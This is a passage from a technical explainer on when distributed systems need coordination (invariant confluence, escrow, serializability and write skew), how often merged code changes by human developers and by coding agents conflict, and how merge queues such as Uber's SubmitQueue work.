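For the other direction, suppose a system has all four properties but its transactions are not invariant-confluent. Then there are two valid states with a common ancestor whose merge is invalid. If two servers lose their connection, one can run the transactions that lead to the first state while the other runs those that lead to the second. Neither server can detect whether the other is busy or idle. If the other were idle, committing would be safe, so the second property requires each server to commit. When the connection returns, the third property requires them to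 merge, and the merged state breaks the invariant, which contradicts the first property. In the bank example, a server that reads a balance of 100 cannot detect whether the other has just paid out 60.

The table lists some common cases, most of them from the same paper.

| Invariant | Operation | Safe without coordination? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every employee has a last name | Any change | Yes | A merge adds no record that wasn't already in one of the copies |
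| ID numbers are unique | Add an employee with a chosen number | No | One server adds Stan as number 5 and another adds Mary as number 5 |
| ID numbers are unique | Let the server pick a number from its own range | Yes | The ranges don't overlap |
| Order numbers have no gaps | Add an order | No | A server doesn't know which numbers the others have used |
| Every employee's department exists | Add employees or departments | Yes | A merge removes nothing |
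| Every employee's department exists | Delete a department | No | Another server may be adding an employee to it |
| Every employee's department exists | Delete a department and everyone in it | Yes | The merge also deletes the employee just added |
| The balance is never negative | Deposit | Yes | Deposits only raise it |
| The balance is never negative | Withdraw | No | Each withdrawal may use the same money |
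| At least one user remains | Remove a user | No | Two servers may remove the last two users |

Small changes in a requirement can determine whether coordination is needed. Giving a record a specific ID requires it, while giving it any unused ID does not. "Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems" also finds that ten of the twelve invariants in TPC-C, a standard database benchmark modelled on a wholesale supplier, can be preserved without coordination. The other two require consecutive order numbers. The paper's prototype gave each order a temporary ID and assigned the real number at the last moment, on a single server. It processed over 12.7 million new orders per second on 200 servers, 25 times as many as earlier systems.

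*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) has since brought CRDTs, invariant confluence and several related results under one criterion. Roughly, a system must coordinate when it has to make a choice that permanently rules out another possible outcome, such as naming the winner of an election. Approving a withdrawal of 60 is such a choice when the account holds 100 and someone else may also want to withdraw 60.

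### Dividing the money in advance

Servers can sometimes coordinate ahead of time through escrow, a method in which they divide the amount that they can safely spend and each spends its own share freely. Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, built escrow into a CRDT called a bounded counter. An account with 100 and a minimum of zero has 100 "rights", each allowing the withdrawal of one unit. If two servers get 50 rights each, each can immediately approve withdrawals totaling up to 50 without contacting the other.

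A withdrawal of 60 at A exceeds its share. The server can refuse it or ask B for ten more rights. If B agrees, A has 60 and B has 40. A pays out the 60, and a later request for 60 at B fails because only 40 is left in the account. At any time,

rights at A = initial share + deposits at A + rights received − rights given away − withdrawals at A.

Only server A can use or transfer A's rights, so its records always include everything that reduces them. Those records may not yet include rights that B has sent to A. A's own count can therefore be too low but never too high, so the balance can't go below zero.

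However, a server sometimes refuses a withdrawal the account could cover. If the connection to B is down, A must turn away a customer who wants 60, although the account holds 100. Servers can reduce the problem by transferring spare rights to each other in the background. Balegas and colleagues tested this across data centres in the eastern US, the western US and Europe. They started a counter at 6,000 and had clients reduce it until it ran out. Most operations were fast, but occasionally one was delayed while a server obtained more rights.

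In a comparison test, an ordinary replicated counter went past its limit even though its clients checked that the value was positive before each reduction. The excess grew with the number of clients, while the bounded counter never exceeded its limit. At low load, the bounded counter added only about 2 milliseconds to each operation, much less than the 80 to 163 milliseconds for a round trip between two data centres.

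### Coordinating only the unsafe operations

Escrow suits quantities that servers can divide, but a prescription for one box of aspirin can't be split between two pharmacies. *Just-Right Consistency* (Shapiro, Bieniusa and colleagues, 2018) uses this example, based on Denmark's national medicine records. Each pharmacy checks that the prescription has at least one box left, hands over the medicine and reduces the count. If a patient presents the same prescription in two towns at once, both checks succeed and the patient gets two boxes.

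The pharmacies can prevent duplicate deliveries without coordinating every operation. Reading a prescription or adding a box to it can't invalidate another pharmacy's check. Only two deliveries on the same prescription can interfere, so the system could make those wait for each other and let everything else run freely. But patients would then be unable to collect their medicine when the network failed, so the designers of the Danish system accepted some risk of duplicate deliveries.

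Designers can also choose which operation has to wait. *Invariant Safety for Distributed Applications* (Nair, Petri and Shapiro, 2019) describes an auction in which Charlie bids $105 in China, but a network fault keeps the bid from reaching Australia. Alice closes the auction there and declares Bob the winner with $100. The paper's solution gives each server a token that allows it to accept bids, and a server must collect all the tokens before it can close the auction. This keeps the frequent bids fast, because only closing, which happens once, has to wait for the other servers.

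To find such problems, Nair and colleagues treat the merge as an operation with its own precondition. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers, the invariant is that their sum may not exceed 10, and the merge takes the larger value in each position. From (4, 5), one server can move to (5, 5) and another to (4, 6). Both sums are 10, but merging the two states gives (5, 6), whose sum is 11. Their tool checks whether each operation preserves the invariant and keeps every possible merge safe. It checks operations one at a time, without simulating parallel servers, but someone first has to write down the invariant.

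### Serializability and write skew

Serializability can protect a database's invariants even when nobody has written them down. A system is serializable if concurrent transactions always have the same effect as running them one at a time in some order. If two withdrawals of 60 are made from a balance of 100, whichever goes first leaves 40, so the other fails. Ports and Grittner (2012) explain in *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* that this appeals to programmers because a transaction that does the right thing when it runs alone also does so in any mix of transactions.

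A CRDT doesn't guarantee that the merged result is one the agents could have reached by working one after the other. Suppose an online shop keeps a set of active checkout pages, which starts empty and should end up with exactly one page. Agent A adds `new` and removes `old`, while agent B adds `old` and removes `new`. In one common kind of CRDT, an addition wins over a concurrent removal, so the merged set contains both pages. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, only one page would have remained. According to *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), a paper on multi-agent systems, no merge can restore a serial order when the order of the operations matters.

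Many databases also offer a weaker guarantee called snapshot isolation. Each transaction reads from a snapshot of the data as it was when the transaction began, and the database doesn't let two simultaneous transactions change the same row. This stops the double withdrawal, because both transactions change the account's balance, but it doesn't stop write skew, in which two transactions read the same data but change different parts of it. In Ports and Grittner's example, two doctors, Alice and Bob, both want to go home, but their hospital needs at least one doctor on call.

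| Step | Alice's transaction | Bob's transaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts two doctors on call | |
| 2 | | Counts two doctors on call |
| 3 | Takes Alice off call | |
| 4 | | Takes Bob off call |
| 5 | Commits | Commits |

Either transaction alone would have left one doctor on call, but together they leave none. The database reports no conflict because they changed different rows. Under serializability, the second transaction would have counted only one doctor on call and made no change.

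Checking transactions in pairs misses some anomalies. In another of their examples, a clerk's transaction looks up today's batch number to file a receipt. Before it saves the receipt, a second transaction closes the batch and a third prints the batch's total. The receipt then goes into the closed batch, so the printed total is wrong. Without the third transaction, which only reads data, the result would be the same as if the clerk had finished before the batch closed.

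PostgreSQL, a widely used database, prevents these anomalies by tracking which transactions read data that others then changed. When it detects a pattern that every such anomaly contains, it cancels a transaction, which the application can run again. Some cancelled transactions would have been harmless. In Ports and Grittner's benchmarks, this protection reduced performance by less than 7% compared with snapshot isolation. One early user was the Wisconsin court system, where hundreds of tables and more than 20 programmers writing new queries made it impractical to analyse how every query might interact with every other. Undetected errors could have affected records such as arrest warrants.

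Coordination hurts performance more when the data is spread over long distances or many clients compete for it. Bailis and colleagues estimated that only about 12 transactions competing for the same data could run each second if each had to coordinate between Virginia and Oregon. In Balegas and colleagues' tests, a strongly consistent counter rejected a write if another client had updated the counter first. Half of the operations failed with 100 clients, and 90% with 200.

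Many applications still do without serializability. *Aurora DSQL* (Brooker, van der Merwe and colleagues, 2026) describes a new Amazon database that offers only snapshot isolation, partly because serializability would have forced it to cancel more transactions. The paper also reports that few customers of Aurora, an older Amazon database, use serializability in production. Developers can prevent write skew by locking the rows they read, or by designing the data so that conflicting transactions have to change the same row, but they have to notice the danger first.

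### How far the comparison with code goes

Git handles parallel work much as snapshot isolation does. Each agent's worktree is a snapshot of the base, and Git checks only for overlapping edits. The price cache described earlier is an example of write skew, because the two agents edited different places and each agent's change made the other's assumption false.

Several of the rules for data also apply to code. The rule that every function the program calls must exist resembles the rule about departments. Agents can add functions and calls in parallel, but deleting or renaming a function is unsafe because another agent may be adding a call to it. Keeping the old name alongside the new one for a while avoids the problem. If a project numbers its files in sequence, two agents may both create number 43, whereas names based on a random ID are very unlikely to clash. Escrow can work for countable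 resources. In the earlier example, where three agents each open a database connection but only two are available, a coordinator could hand out two permits, and the third agent would have to ask for one.

The comparison with databases fails when a database would rerun a transaction. The rerun reads the current data and may decide differently, as Bob's would if Alice had already gone home. A diff contains only the result of an agent's decisions, so the merged program has the stale-price bug whether Git applies A's diff or B's first. To match a database, B would have to repeat its task on a version that already contains the cache. It might then notice the cache and clear it, but repeating the task could take minutes instead of milliseconds. Making B wait for A to finish also takes time. Amazon's engineers have seen outages in which database operators went to lunch while holding locks, and an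 agent that holds a lock during a long task would block others in the same way.

Serializability also assumes that each transaction is correct from any valid starting state. An agent tests its change against only one starting version of the code, so someone still has to test each new version even if the agents work strictly in sequence.

A database also tracks which rows a transaction has read. It is harder to tell what an agent's change depends on, since the agent may have searched the whole project and relied on the absence of something, such as a second function that changes prices. *S-Bus* (2026) tries to reconstruct which shared data agents have read so that it can reject updates based on old information. For code, treating every file an agent has opened as a dependency would cause many false alarms.

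Invariant confluence tests a fixed set of invariants, and Bailis and colleagues warn that it protects only the ones that programmers have specified correctly. But a code change can create a new invariant. The rule that every price change must clear the cached copy did not exist until agent A added the cache, so nobody could have listed it before the two agents started.

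## How often replayed merges of human and agent changes fail

Researchers can use a project's Git history to measure how often parallel changes break each other. Git usually stores a merge as a commit with two parents, one from each branch. A researcher can later find the parents' common ancestor, have Git merge the parents again without human help, build the result and run the project's tests. Xu and colleagues call this a merge replay.

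The replayed merge can differ from the one in the project's history. Developers who notice a failure while merging often repair it before they commit, so the committed version may work even though the two changes conflicted. The replay produces Git's unrepaired result, which reveals the conflict, and comparing it with the committed version shows how the developers fixed it. The method misses merges that leave no two-parent commit, because some projects squash each pull request into one ordinary commit and some developers copy code between branches by hand.

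### What a textual merge leaves out

Git merges text quickly and in the same way for every programming language. Building an old version of a program is harder because it may need a compiler or library that is no longer available. Shen and colleagues, for example, spent a year on the merges of 208 Java projects. Many studies therefore count only textual conflicts.

In *Proactive Detection of Collaboration Conflicts*, Brun, Holmes and colleagues (2011) replayed 3,562 merges from nine open-source projects, including Git, and found textual conflicts in 564 (16%). The study was groundwork for Crystal, a tool that merges and tests colleagues' work in the background. The researchers could build and test the clean merges in only three projects, because the other six had no substantial test suite that they could run. The last column of the table divides the build and test failures by the number of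 clean merges.

| Project | Merges | Textual conflicts | Clean merges | Build failures | Test failures | Clean merges that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git | 1,362 | 227 (17%) | 1,135 | 2 | 53 | 4.8% |
| Perl5, a programming language | 185 | 14 (8%) | 171 | 7 | 51 | 33.9% |
| Voldemort, a storage system | 147 | 25 (17%) | 122 | 15 | 5 | 16.4% |
| All three | 1,694 | 266 (16%) | 1,428 | 24 | 109 | 9.3% |

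Perl5 had the lowest rate of textual conflicts of the three projects and would have ranked as the safest by that measure alone, but a third of its clean merges failed. Git and Voldemort had the same rate of textual conflicts, yet clean merges failed more than three times as often in Voldemort. Three projects are too few to establish a general relationship between the two rates.

The combined 9.3% mostly reflects Git, which supplied 80% of the merges. The paper's table shows 133 build and test failures in 1,428 clean merges, which is 9.3%. The paper's text gives the rate as 33% of clean merges, but 33% is the failures' share of all 399 conflicts, including textual ones.

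Kasi and Sarma, who developed Cassandra, a tool that schedules tasks to avoid conflicts, found similarly wide ranges in four projects. According to Barros Filho and Borba, textual conflicts affected 7.6% to 19.3% of merges, depending on the project, build conflicts 2.1% to 14.7%, and test conflicts 5.6% to 35%. Barros Filho and Borba take the two studies as evidence that all three kinds of conflict occur in practice, but warn that both have imprecisions and cover few projects.

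### Failures that the merge did not cause

A merged program can fail for reasons unrelated to the merge. One of the branches may already have been broken, a test may pass and fail at random, or a server that supplies a library may be offline. Brun and colleagues count a test conflict whenever the merged program builds but fails its tests, whether or not both branches passed beforehand, so some of their 133 failures may predate the merges.

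It can be hard to tell whether a merge caused a build failure. *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks* (Brun, Holmes and colleagues, 2013) describes a case from Voldemort in November 2009. A developer merged two branches without a textual conflict, and the compiler then reported four errors, all from references to a type that did not exist in the merged program. Eight minutes later the developer merged a third branch, which solved the problem. This is a build conflict if both branches compiled before the merge. If one of them already referred to the missing type, the fault existed before the merge.

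*Build Conflicts in The Wild* (da Silva, Borba and Pires, 2022) shows how large this error can be. The study examined 57,065 merges in 451 Java projects that used Travis, a continuous-integration service, and found that 4,252 of the merged versions (7.5%) did not build. Most of these failures came from the build environment, for example when a build exceeded Travis's time limit or a package server didn't respond.

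To identify the real conflicts, the researchers matched the error in each build log with the two sets of changes. In one merge from the Quickml project, the error was a missing method. One parent had renamed the method and the other had added a call to it under the old name, so the researchers counted the merge as a conflict. Where their scripts couldn't make such a match, they checked that both parents had built and that the merge commit contained only the parents' changes, or they inspected the case by hand. They found 239 build conflicts in 65 merges. Counting every broken build as a conflict would have raised the rate from 0.11% of merges to 7.5%.

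Shen and colleagues built or tested a merge only if both parents passed that step on their own. Of 117,218 merges, 15,886 (13.6%) had a textual conflict. Among the 101,332 that merged cleanly, 79 had build conflicts and 33 had test conflicts, a combined 0.11%. The rate in Brun and colleagues' three projects is more than 80 times as high.

### Why the strict count is too low

The 0.11% understates the problem, partly because its denominator includes merges that were never tested. Shen and colleagues skipped any merge whose parents didn't build, and they don't report how many they skipped. If only a tenth of the clean merges could be built, the rate among those would be 1.1%. The researchers also found no test files in 17 of the 208 projects, so merges in those projects couldn't reveal a test conflict.

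Requiring both parents to build also excludes real conflicts, because a branch with an unrelated error can still conflict with the other branch. In da Silva and colleagues' sample, only 51% of the build conflicts came from merges in which both parents had built, so this rule would have discarded the rest.

The subtraction described earlier avoids this loss for tests. It is harder to apply to builds because one compilation error can hide another. Shen and colleagues counted only the errors from the first build of each merged program, and acknowledge that they may have missed hidden ones.

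A replay stops when Git can't finish a merge, so it misses any further failures behind the textual conflict. In an earlier study of 35 Java projects, *Automatic Detection and Resolution of Software Merge Conflicts*, Shen and Meng (2021) found 21 build conflicts by compiling clean merges. They then read merges that Git couldn't complete in four of the projects and found 79 more build conflicts. In those merges, a developer who resolved only the overlapping lines would still have had a program that didn't compile.

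Da Silva and colleagues believe that public history also misses most build conflicts, because developers combine their work with the main branch and repair it on their own computers before they publish. They contrast their low numbers with an earlier study, in which researchers counted 398 build conflicts over three months as developers pulled changes from Chromium, the open-source browser project, into Microsoft's Edge browser.

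Brun and colleagues' 9.3% is probably too high, as it seems to include failures that the merges did not cause, while Shen and colleagues' 0.11% leaves out many failures that merges did cause. The projects also differ in language, age and testing habits, so the rates might still differ after correcting both errors.

### What breaks when the text merges cleanly

In most build conflicts, one branch changes or removes a definition and the other adds a new use of it. The table lists the causes of the 239 build conflicts that da Silva and colleagues found.

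| Cause | Conflicts | A typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Missing name | 157 (66%) | One developer renames or deletes a class, and another adds code that uses it |
| Wrong arguments | 26 (11%) | One adds a parameter to a method, and another adds a call without it |
| Project rules | 22 (9%) | One updates the licence text that every file must carry, and another adds files with the old text |
| Wrong type | 17 (7%) | One updates a library whose method now returns a different type, and another adds code that expects the old type |
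| Missing method | 12 (5%) | One adds a method that all classes of some kind must have, and another adds such a class without it |
| Duplicate definition | 5 (2%) | Both add the same method to one class |

Shen and colleagues found much the same pattern. Of their 107 build conflicts, 99 combined an addition on one branch with an update or deletion on the other. In 26 of the 107, at least one side had edited a build script, the file that specifies which libraries a program needs and how to assemble it. Da Silva and colleagues excluded build scripts, which is another reason their count is low.

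In 206 of 320 genuine textual conflicts, developers kept one branch's version and dropped the other's. But in 78 of the 105 build conflicts whose cause Shen and colleagues could identify, developers kept both sides and added edits to make them fit, which suggests that they usually wanted both changes. In 64 of those 78 cases, the added edits resembled ones that one branch had already made elsewhere. For example, a developer who renames a method typically updates every call on their own branch but can't update a call that someone else is still writing, so someone has to update that call after the merge.

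A repair that makes a merged program compile can still leave a fault in it. *Combining Example-Based and Rule-Based Program Transformations to Resolve Build Conflicts* (Towqir, He and colleagues, 2026) studies 88 build conflicts, presents a tool for repairing them, and gives an example based on a real project. One branch renames a class from `TypeSerializerConfig` to `SerializerConfig` and changes the keyword the program looks for in its settings file from `type-serializer` to `serializer`. The other branch adds a function that uses the old class name and the old keyword. Correcting the class name makes the merged program compile, but the added function still looks for `type-serializer`, so it will ignore settings written with `serializer`.

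These rates come from Java code. Da Silva and colleagues point out that a missing method would not break the build in Python or Ruby. The same pair of changes would therefore count as a test conflict, or go undetected in a replay if no test ran the faulty line.

### What the failing tests reveal

Many test conflicts are compilation errors in the test code rather than faults in the program's behaviour. Shen and colleagues examined 46 test conflicts and could explain 39. In 28 of the 39, the merged test code contained a broken reference or a duplicate definition. These errors appear late because the build tools compile the test code only when they are about to run it. In 13 of the 28, both branches had added the same method at different places in a file, and Git had kept both copies.

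In the other 11, a test on one branch conflicted with program code on the other. In one case, a developer changed an error message to give the exact location of the fault in the input data, while another developer added a test that expected the old wording. The merged program worked as the first developer intended, and the team fixed the conflict by correcting the test. A test conflict can therefore mean that the test is out of date, so someone has to find out whether the test or the code is wrong.

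Mismatches of this kind make up 24% of the 46 test conflicts. In Shen and Meng's earlier study, they made up three of only four test conflicts (75%). The larger sample is the better guide, also because the researchers in the earlier study found just one of the four conflicts by running tests and the other three by reading code.

All 39 explained conflicts came from edits to different parts of the program, such as separate methods or classes. SafeMerge, the verification tool described earlier, can't relate edits in separate methods. Shen and colleagues tried without success to run it on their test conflicts.

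None of these counts would include the price-cache fault, because a replay reveals a fault in behaviour only if an existing test exposes it.

### Agents' pull requests against the main branch

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AGENTICFLICT*, ran the largest of these replays on agents' work, merging pull requests by five coding agents with their target branches. Git reported a textual conflict in 29,609 of 107,026 pull requests, or 27.67%. Half of the conflicting pull requests had conflicts in at most two files, but some conflicts were very large, and the average conflicting pull request had 540 conflicting lines.

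Conflict rates ranged from 15.43% for GitHub's Copilot to 32.31% for OpenAI's Codex, with Cursor at 20.06%, Devin at 23.04% and Claude Code at 26.86%. A table in the same paper gives slightly lower rates, from 15.24% to 31.85%. The difference seems to come from 1,493 pull requests that the researchers counted as neither clean nor conflicting but included in the table's totals. Codex wrote 69% of the pull requests, so the overall rate depends heavily on how people used it.

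The comparison doesn't show that Codex's code is harder to merge, because Ogenrwot and Businge did not adjust for the repositories in which each agent worked, the size of its changes or how long those changes waited. The conflict rate rose with size, from 9.9% among the smallest pull requests, which had a median of two changed lines, to nearly 30% at a median of 25 lines. It levelled off at 32% to 33% between 46 and 185 lines and fell slightly for larger changes.

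Conflicts probably also become more likely the longer a pull request stays open, because the main branch keeps changing. Brun and colleagues (2013) found that in the human projects, 20% of the branch pairs that could have merged cleanly at some point later developed a textual conflict. Ogenrwot and Businge merged each closed pull request with the main branch as it stood when the request was closed, but merged open ones with the current version, so an abandoned pull request that nobody has closed can accumulate conflicts for months.

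The sample also contains only unmerged pull requests. The researchers left out merged ones because developers had already resolved any conflicts in them, often without leaving a record of the earlier state. Leaving them out probably makes the 27.67% rate higher than the rate for all agent pull requests, because a conflict can itself prevent a merge. In OpenAI's Codex repository, for example, a contributor abandoned a pull request after being unable to resolve a conflict.

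### Pairs of agent changes

A conflict with the main branch may involve a change by a person or by another agent. Xu and colleagues tried to isolate conflicts between agents by merging pairs of agent pull requests that were open at the same time. The ten busiest repositories contained 91.4% of these pairs, so the researchers took only one pair from each repository to keep a few projects from dominating the result.

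They could replay the merge for 716 of the 747 pairs they selected. When both changes came from the same agent product, such as Codex, 119 of 601 pairs (19.8%) had a textual conflict. When the changes came from different products, 48 of 115 pairs (41.7%) did. The 95% confidence intervals, 16.8% to 23.2% and 33.1% to 50.9%, don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The cause of the gap is less clear. Xu and colleagues read the conflicts as a sign that agents are unaware of each other's work, but that applies equally to two separate runs of the same product. Some developers may give the same task to two different products and keep the better answer, in which case the two changes would overlap and nobody would want to merge both. Mixed pairs are also rare, making up only 0.5% of all pairs that were open together.

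Even the same-agent rate may include conflicts between one agent's change and other work on the main branch. Suppose agent A starts from Monday's version of the main branch and agent B from Friday's. Their latest common ancestor is Monday's version, so B's side of the merge includes every change made to the main branch between Monday and Friday. If A's change overlaps with a human edit from Wednesday, Git reports a conflict between the two pull requests, although B never touched those lines.

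In the 167 conflicting pairs, Git reported conflicts over 1,646 files, and about 42% of these conflicts concerned whole files. In 26.8% of all conflicts, one side had deleted a file that the other had changed, and in 15.1%, both sides had created a file with the same name but different contents. These are shares of conflicts, not pairs, so a single pair that reorganised a large directory could account for hundreds of conflicts. Most of the affected files (84.4%) contained program code, and only 3.9% were lists of required libraries.

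### Comparing the rates

The table brings the main rates together. Each percentage is a share of the number in the third column.

| Source | What Git merged | Number | Textual conflict | Build failure | Test failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brun and colleagues, nine projects | Human merges | 3,562 | 16% | Not run | Not run |
| Brun and colleagues, three projects | Human merges | 1,694 | 16% | 1.4% | 6.4% |
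| Brun and colleagues, nine projects | Merges that people could have made earlier | 292,921 | 19% | Not run | Not run |
| Kasi and Sarma, reported by Barros Filho and Borba | Human merges in four projects | Not given | 7.6–19.3% | 2.1–14.7% | 5.6–35% |
| Shen and colleagues | Merges in 208 projects | 117,218 | 13.6% | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| da Silva and colleagues | Merges in 451 projects | 57,065 | Not counted | 0.11% | Not counted |
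| Ogenrwot and Businge | Unmerged agent pull requests with their target branch | 107,026 | 27.67% | Not run | Not run |
| Xu and colleagues, same agent | Pairs of agent pull requests | 601 | 19.8% | Not run | Not run |
| Xu and colleagues, different agents | Pairs of agent pull requests | 115 | 41.7% | Not run | Not run |

The textual conflict rates for completed human merges are broadly comparable, since they are all calculated as a share of merges that developers made. All are around one in seven. The build failure rates reported by Shen and colleagues and by da Silva and colleagues are also of the same order of magnitude. Both studies used Java projects and excluded failures that the merge did not cause, though by different rules.

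The agents' 27.67% and the human 14% to 16% don't show that agents conflict twice as often, because the figures come from different kinds of changes. The human figures cover branches that developers chose to merge when it suited them, while the agents' figure covers pull requests that nobody merged. A fair comparison would need human pull requests from the same repositories, which Ogenrwot and Businge plan to add.

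Brun and colleagues took branches that developers eventually merged and tried the merge at each earlier commit. These merges are a closer human counterpart to the pairs of agent changes, because Xu and colleagues also combined work at moments that no developer had chosen. Of the human merges, 19% had a textual conflict, almost the same as the 19.8% for pairs from the same agent. The match may be a coincidence, because 61% of the human merges came from a single project, Git, while each agent pair came from a different repository. But it doesn't support the idea that agents' changes overlap much more often than people's do.

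The 19.8% rate is also per pair, not per pull request. A pull request open alongside ten others belongs to ten pairs, so its chance of conflicting with at least one of the others can be much higher.

None of the table's figures for agents measures semantic conflicts. Git merged 549 of Xu and colleagues' 716 pairs cleanly, but the researchers did not build or test the merged code. If those pairs failed as often as the clean merges in Brun and colleagues' three projects, about 51 would be broken. At Shen and colleagues' rate, the expected number would be less than one. The evidence from human developers is too uncertain to choose between these estimates, and agents may behave differently from either group.

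Xu and colleagues leave the missing build and test steps to future work, and Ogenrwot and Businge plan to study defects that appear after merging. Neither study tracked whether projects later reverted agents' merged changes, though such reverts might reveal some faults that no test had caught. Their data also covers older agents, since the pull requests in Xu and colleagues' study end in July 2025 and Ogenrwot and Businge downloaded theirs in early January 2026. An experiment that did run the tests on pairs of past changes, taken from the Python web framework Django, found almost no interference.

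## Build breakage and merge queues in company codebases and agent-run projects

A few companies that test their main branch all day have published some of the results, which they had without replaying old merges as researchers do. Most of these companies keep their code in a monorepo, a large repository in which thousands of programmers change interdependent code at once. Engineers call a main branch green when it builds and passes its tests, and red when it doesn't.

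### How often the main branch breaks

The most direct measurement comes from Uber. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) examined nine months of changes to the company's iOS and Android apps. In the paper, n changes have a "real conflict" if the first n − 1 leave the main branch green, the last one passes alone, and all n together break it. This applies the subtraction described earlier to whole changes instead of single tests. The probability of a real conflict was about 5% for two changes that affected the same part of the repository and about 40% for 16.

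If the last of 16 changes had an independent 5% chance of conflicting with each of the other 15, its chance of conflicting with at least one would be 1 − 0.95^15, or 54%. The measured figure is lower, which fits the earlier suspicion that conflicts cluster. Neither figure applies to changes in general, because the Uber engineers counted only changes that overlapped in some part of the code.

Uber also found that a change based on a version of the main branch one to ten hours old had a 10% to 20% chance of turning the branch red. That figure includes breakages that weren't caused by real conflicts between changes. In the week before Uber introduced a merge queue, the iOS main branch was green only 52% of the time. A red branch delays releases, and programmers who start work from it run into errors they did not cause.

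### How a merge queue works

Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira and sells a merge queue with its Bitbucket service, described its own use of the queue in 2026. The steps are typical:

1. A programmer adds a pull request that reviewers have approved and that has passed its own checks. The queue normally takes requests in order of arrival.
2. The queue creates a temporary branch from the main branch, the changes ahead in the queue, and the new change.
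3. It builds and tests that branch.
4. If the tests pass, the queue merges the change. If they fail, it ejects the change, leaves the pull request open with the test results, and tests the changes behind it again.

In the earlier example, Left adds a parameter to the function `send` and Right adds a call without it. If Left comes first, it passes and merges. The queue then tests Right on top of Left, the compiler rejects the call, and the queue ejects Right. If Right comes first, the queue ejects Left instead. The author whose change comes second has to repair the conflict, even though neither author made a mistake.

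The simplest queue tests one change at a time. If the tests take 30 minutes and 20 changes arrive each hour, the queue merges at most 2 an hour. By the end of an eight-hour day, 160 changes have arrived and 144 are still waiting. The last of them will merge three days later.

A queue can shorten the wait by testing changes in parallel, on the assumption that the changes ahead will pass. It tests the first change on the main branch, the second on top of the first, the third on top of both, and so on. At 20 changes an hour, about ten such speculative runs are in progress at any moment, and a change that meets no failures merges half an hour after it arrives. But if the first change fails, the queue has to restart the other nine runs, because they all included it. If each change has a 2% chance of failing, the nine changes ahead of the tenth all pass 0.98^9 = 83% of the time. Atlassian's Jira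 team allows 14 builds to run at once.

Batching needs fewer machines than speculation because the queue tests several changes in one run and merges them all if it passes. If each change has a 2% chance of failing, a batch of 20 passes 67% of the time (0.98^20). The rest of the time, the queue has to find the faulty change, which it can do by bisecting, or repeatedly halving the range of suspects. It tests the first ten changes; if they pass, it tests the first 15, and if they fail, the first five. For 20 changes, this takes four or five runs, or up to two and a half hours if they run one after another.

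Suppose the queue splits a batch of 20 changes and tests the first ten and the last ten separately. If two changes conflict semantically and are in different halves, both halves pass. For two randomly placed changes, the chance of being in different halves is 100/190, or 53%. Testing the first five, ten or 15 changes instead avoids this problem, because the fault appears as soon as the tested group includes both conflicting changes. The queue then ejects the later of the two.

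Ananthanarayanan and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the Chromium browser project ran about four hours of tests on each batch of changes and rejected the whole batch if the tests failed. Engineers on duty then looked for the faulty changes manually, and the other changes had to join a new batch.

### What happens when changes arrive faster

Suppose a queue starts a batch every 30 minutes with all the changes that have arrived since the last one. The table shows how often a batch has no failures under two assumptions. In the first, each change has a 2% chance of failing, whatever else is in the batch. In the second, failures come only from conflicts between two changes, and each pair has a 0.2% chance of conflicting.

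| Changes per hour | Batch size | Pairs in the batch | Clean at 2% per change | Clean at 0.2% per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 45 | 82% | 91% |
| 40 | 20 | 190 | 67% | 68% |
| 80 | 40 | 780 | 45% | 21% |
| 200 | 100 | 4,950 | 13% | Under 0.01% |

A team with 40 changes an hour would see about the same failure rate in both cases, so it couldn't tell from that rate alone how well the queue would work if agents doubled the number of changes. Real conflicts cluster, so the last column is probably too pessimistic. Smaller batches would fail less often, but the team would need more machines to run them in parallel.

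GitHub (2026) reports that work by agents has accelerated sharply since the second half of December 2025. In October 2025 the company planned for ten times its capacity, but by February 2026 it was designing for 30 times the current scale.

In many projects, activity on main branches hasn't kept pace with activity on development branches. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) draws on test runs by teams that use the company's continuous-integration service. In its second-quarter edition, runs on development branches were up 7.7% from a year earlier, while runs on main branches were flat. In the previous edition, development-branch activity was up 15% for the median team and main-branch activity was down 7%. Only 70.8% of main-branch runs succeeded in the first quarter of 2026 and 76.7% in the second, down from the mid-80s in 2023 and 2024. The data don't separate semantic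 conflicts from unreliable tests or from changes that were faulty on their own, so the lower success rate may have little to do with conflicts between individually correct changes.

### Predicting which combinations to test

A queue that always assumes success wastes many runs when changes often fail, but preparing for every outcome takes far too many runs. With three changes waiting, the third may end up on top of both, either or neither of the others, so it has four possible runs. The second has two and the first has one, for a total of seven. In general, n waiting changes have 2^n − 1 possible runs, of which only n turn out to matter, so a queue would need 1,023 runs to be sure of getting the ten useful results for ten changes.

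Uber's queue, SubmitQueue, estimates how likely it is to need each run and starts with the likeliest. Suppose that each change passes alone with a probability of 98% and that the first two have a 5% chance of conflicting. The second then passes on top of the first with a probability of 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93. The third change's four runs have these probabilities:

| Run for change 3 | When the queue needs it | Probability |
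|---|---|---|
| Main + 1 + 2 + 3 | Both others merge | 0.98 × 0.93 = 91.1% |
| Main + 1 + 3 | Only change 1 merges | 0.98 × 0.07 = 6.9% |
| Main + 2 + 3 | Only change 2 merges | 0.02 × 0.98 = 2.0% |
| Main + 3 | Neither merges | 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% |

In practice, a statistical model trained on past changes estimates the probabilities. The most useful predictors of a change's success included the number of speculative runs that had already passed and the number of tests the change had passed before submission. The developer's name was also highly predictive.

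Ananthanarayanan and colleagues replayed real iOS changes through several kinds of queue at up to 500 changes an hour. At the top rate, with 500 machines, the median wait in their own queue was about 1.3 times that of a queue with a perfect predictor. A queue that always assumed success took almost nine times as long as the perfect predictor, and one that handled conflicting changes one by one took 80 times as long.

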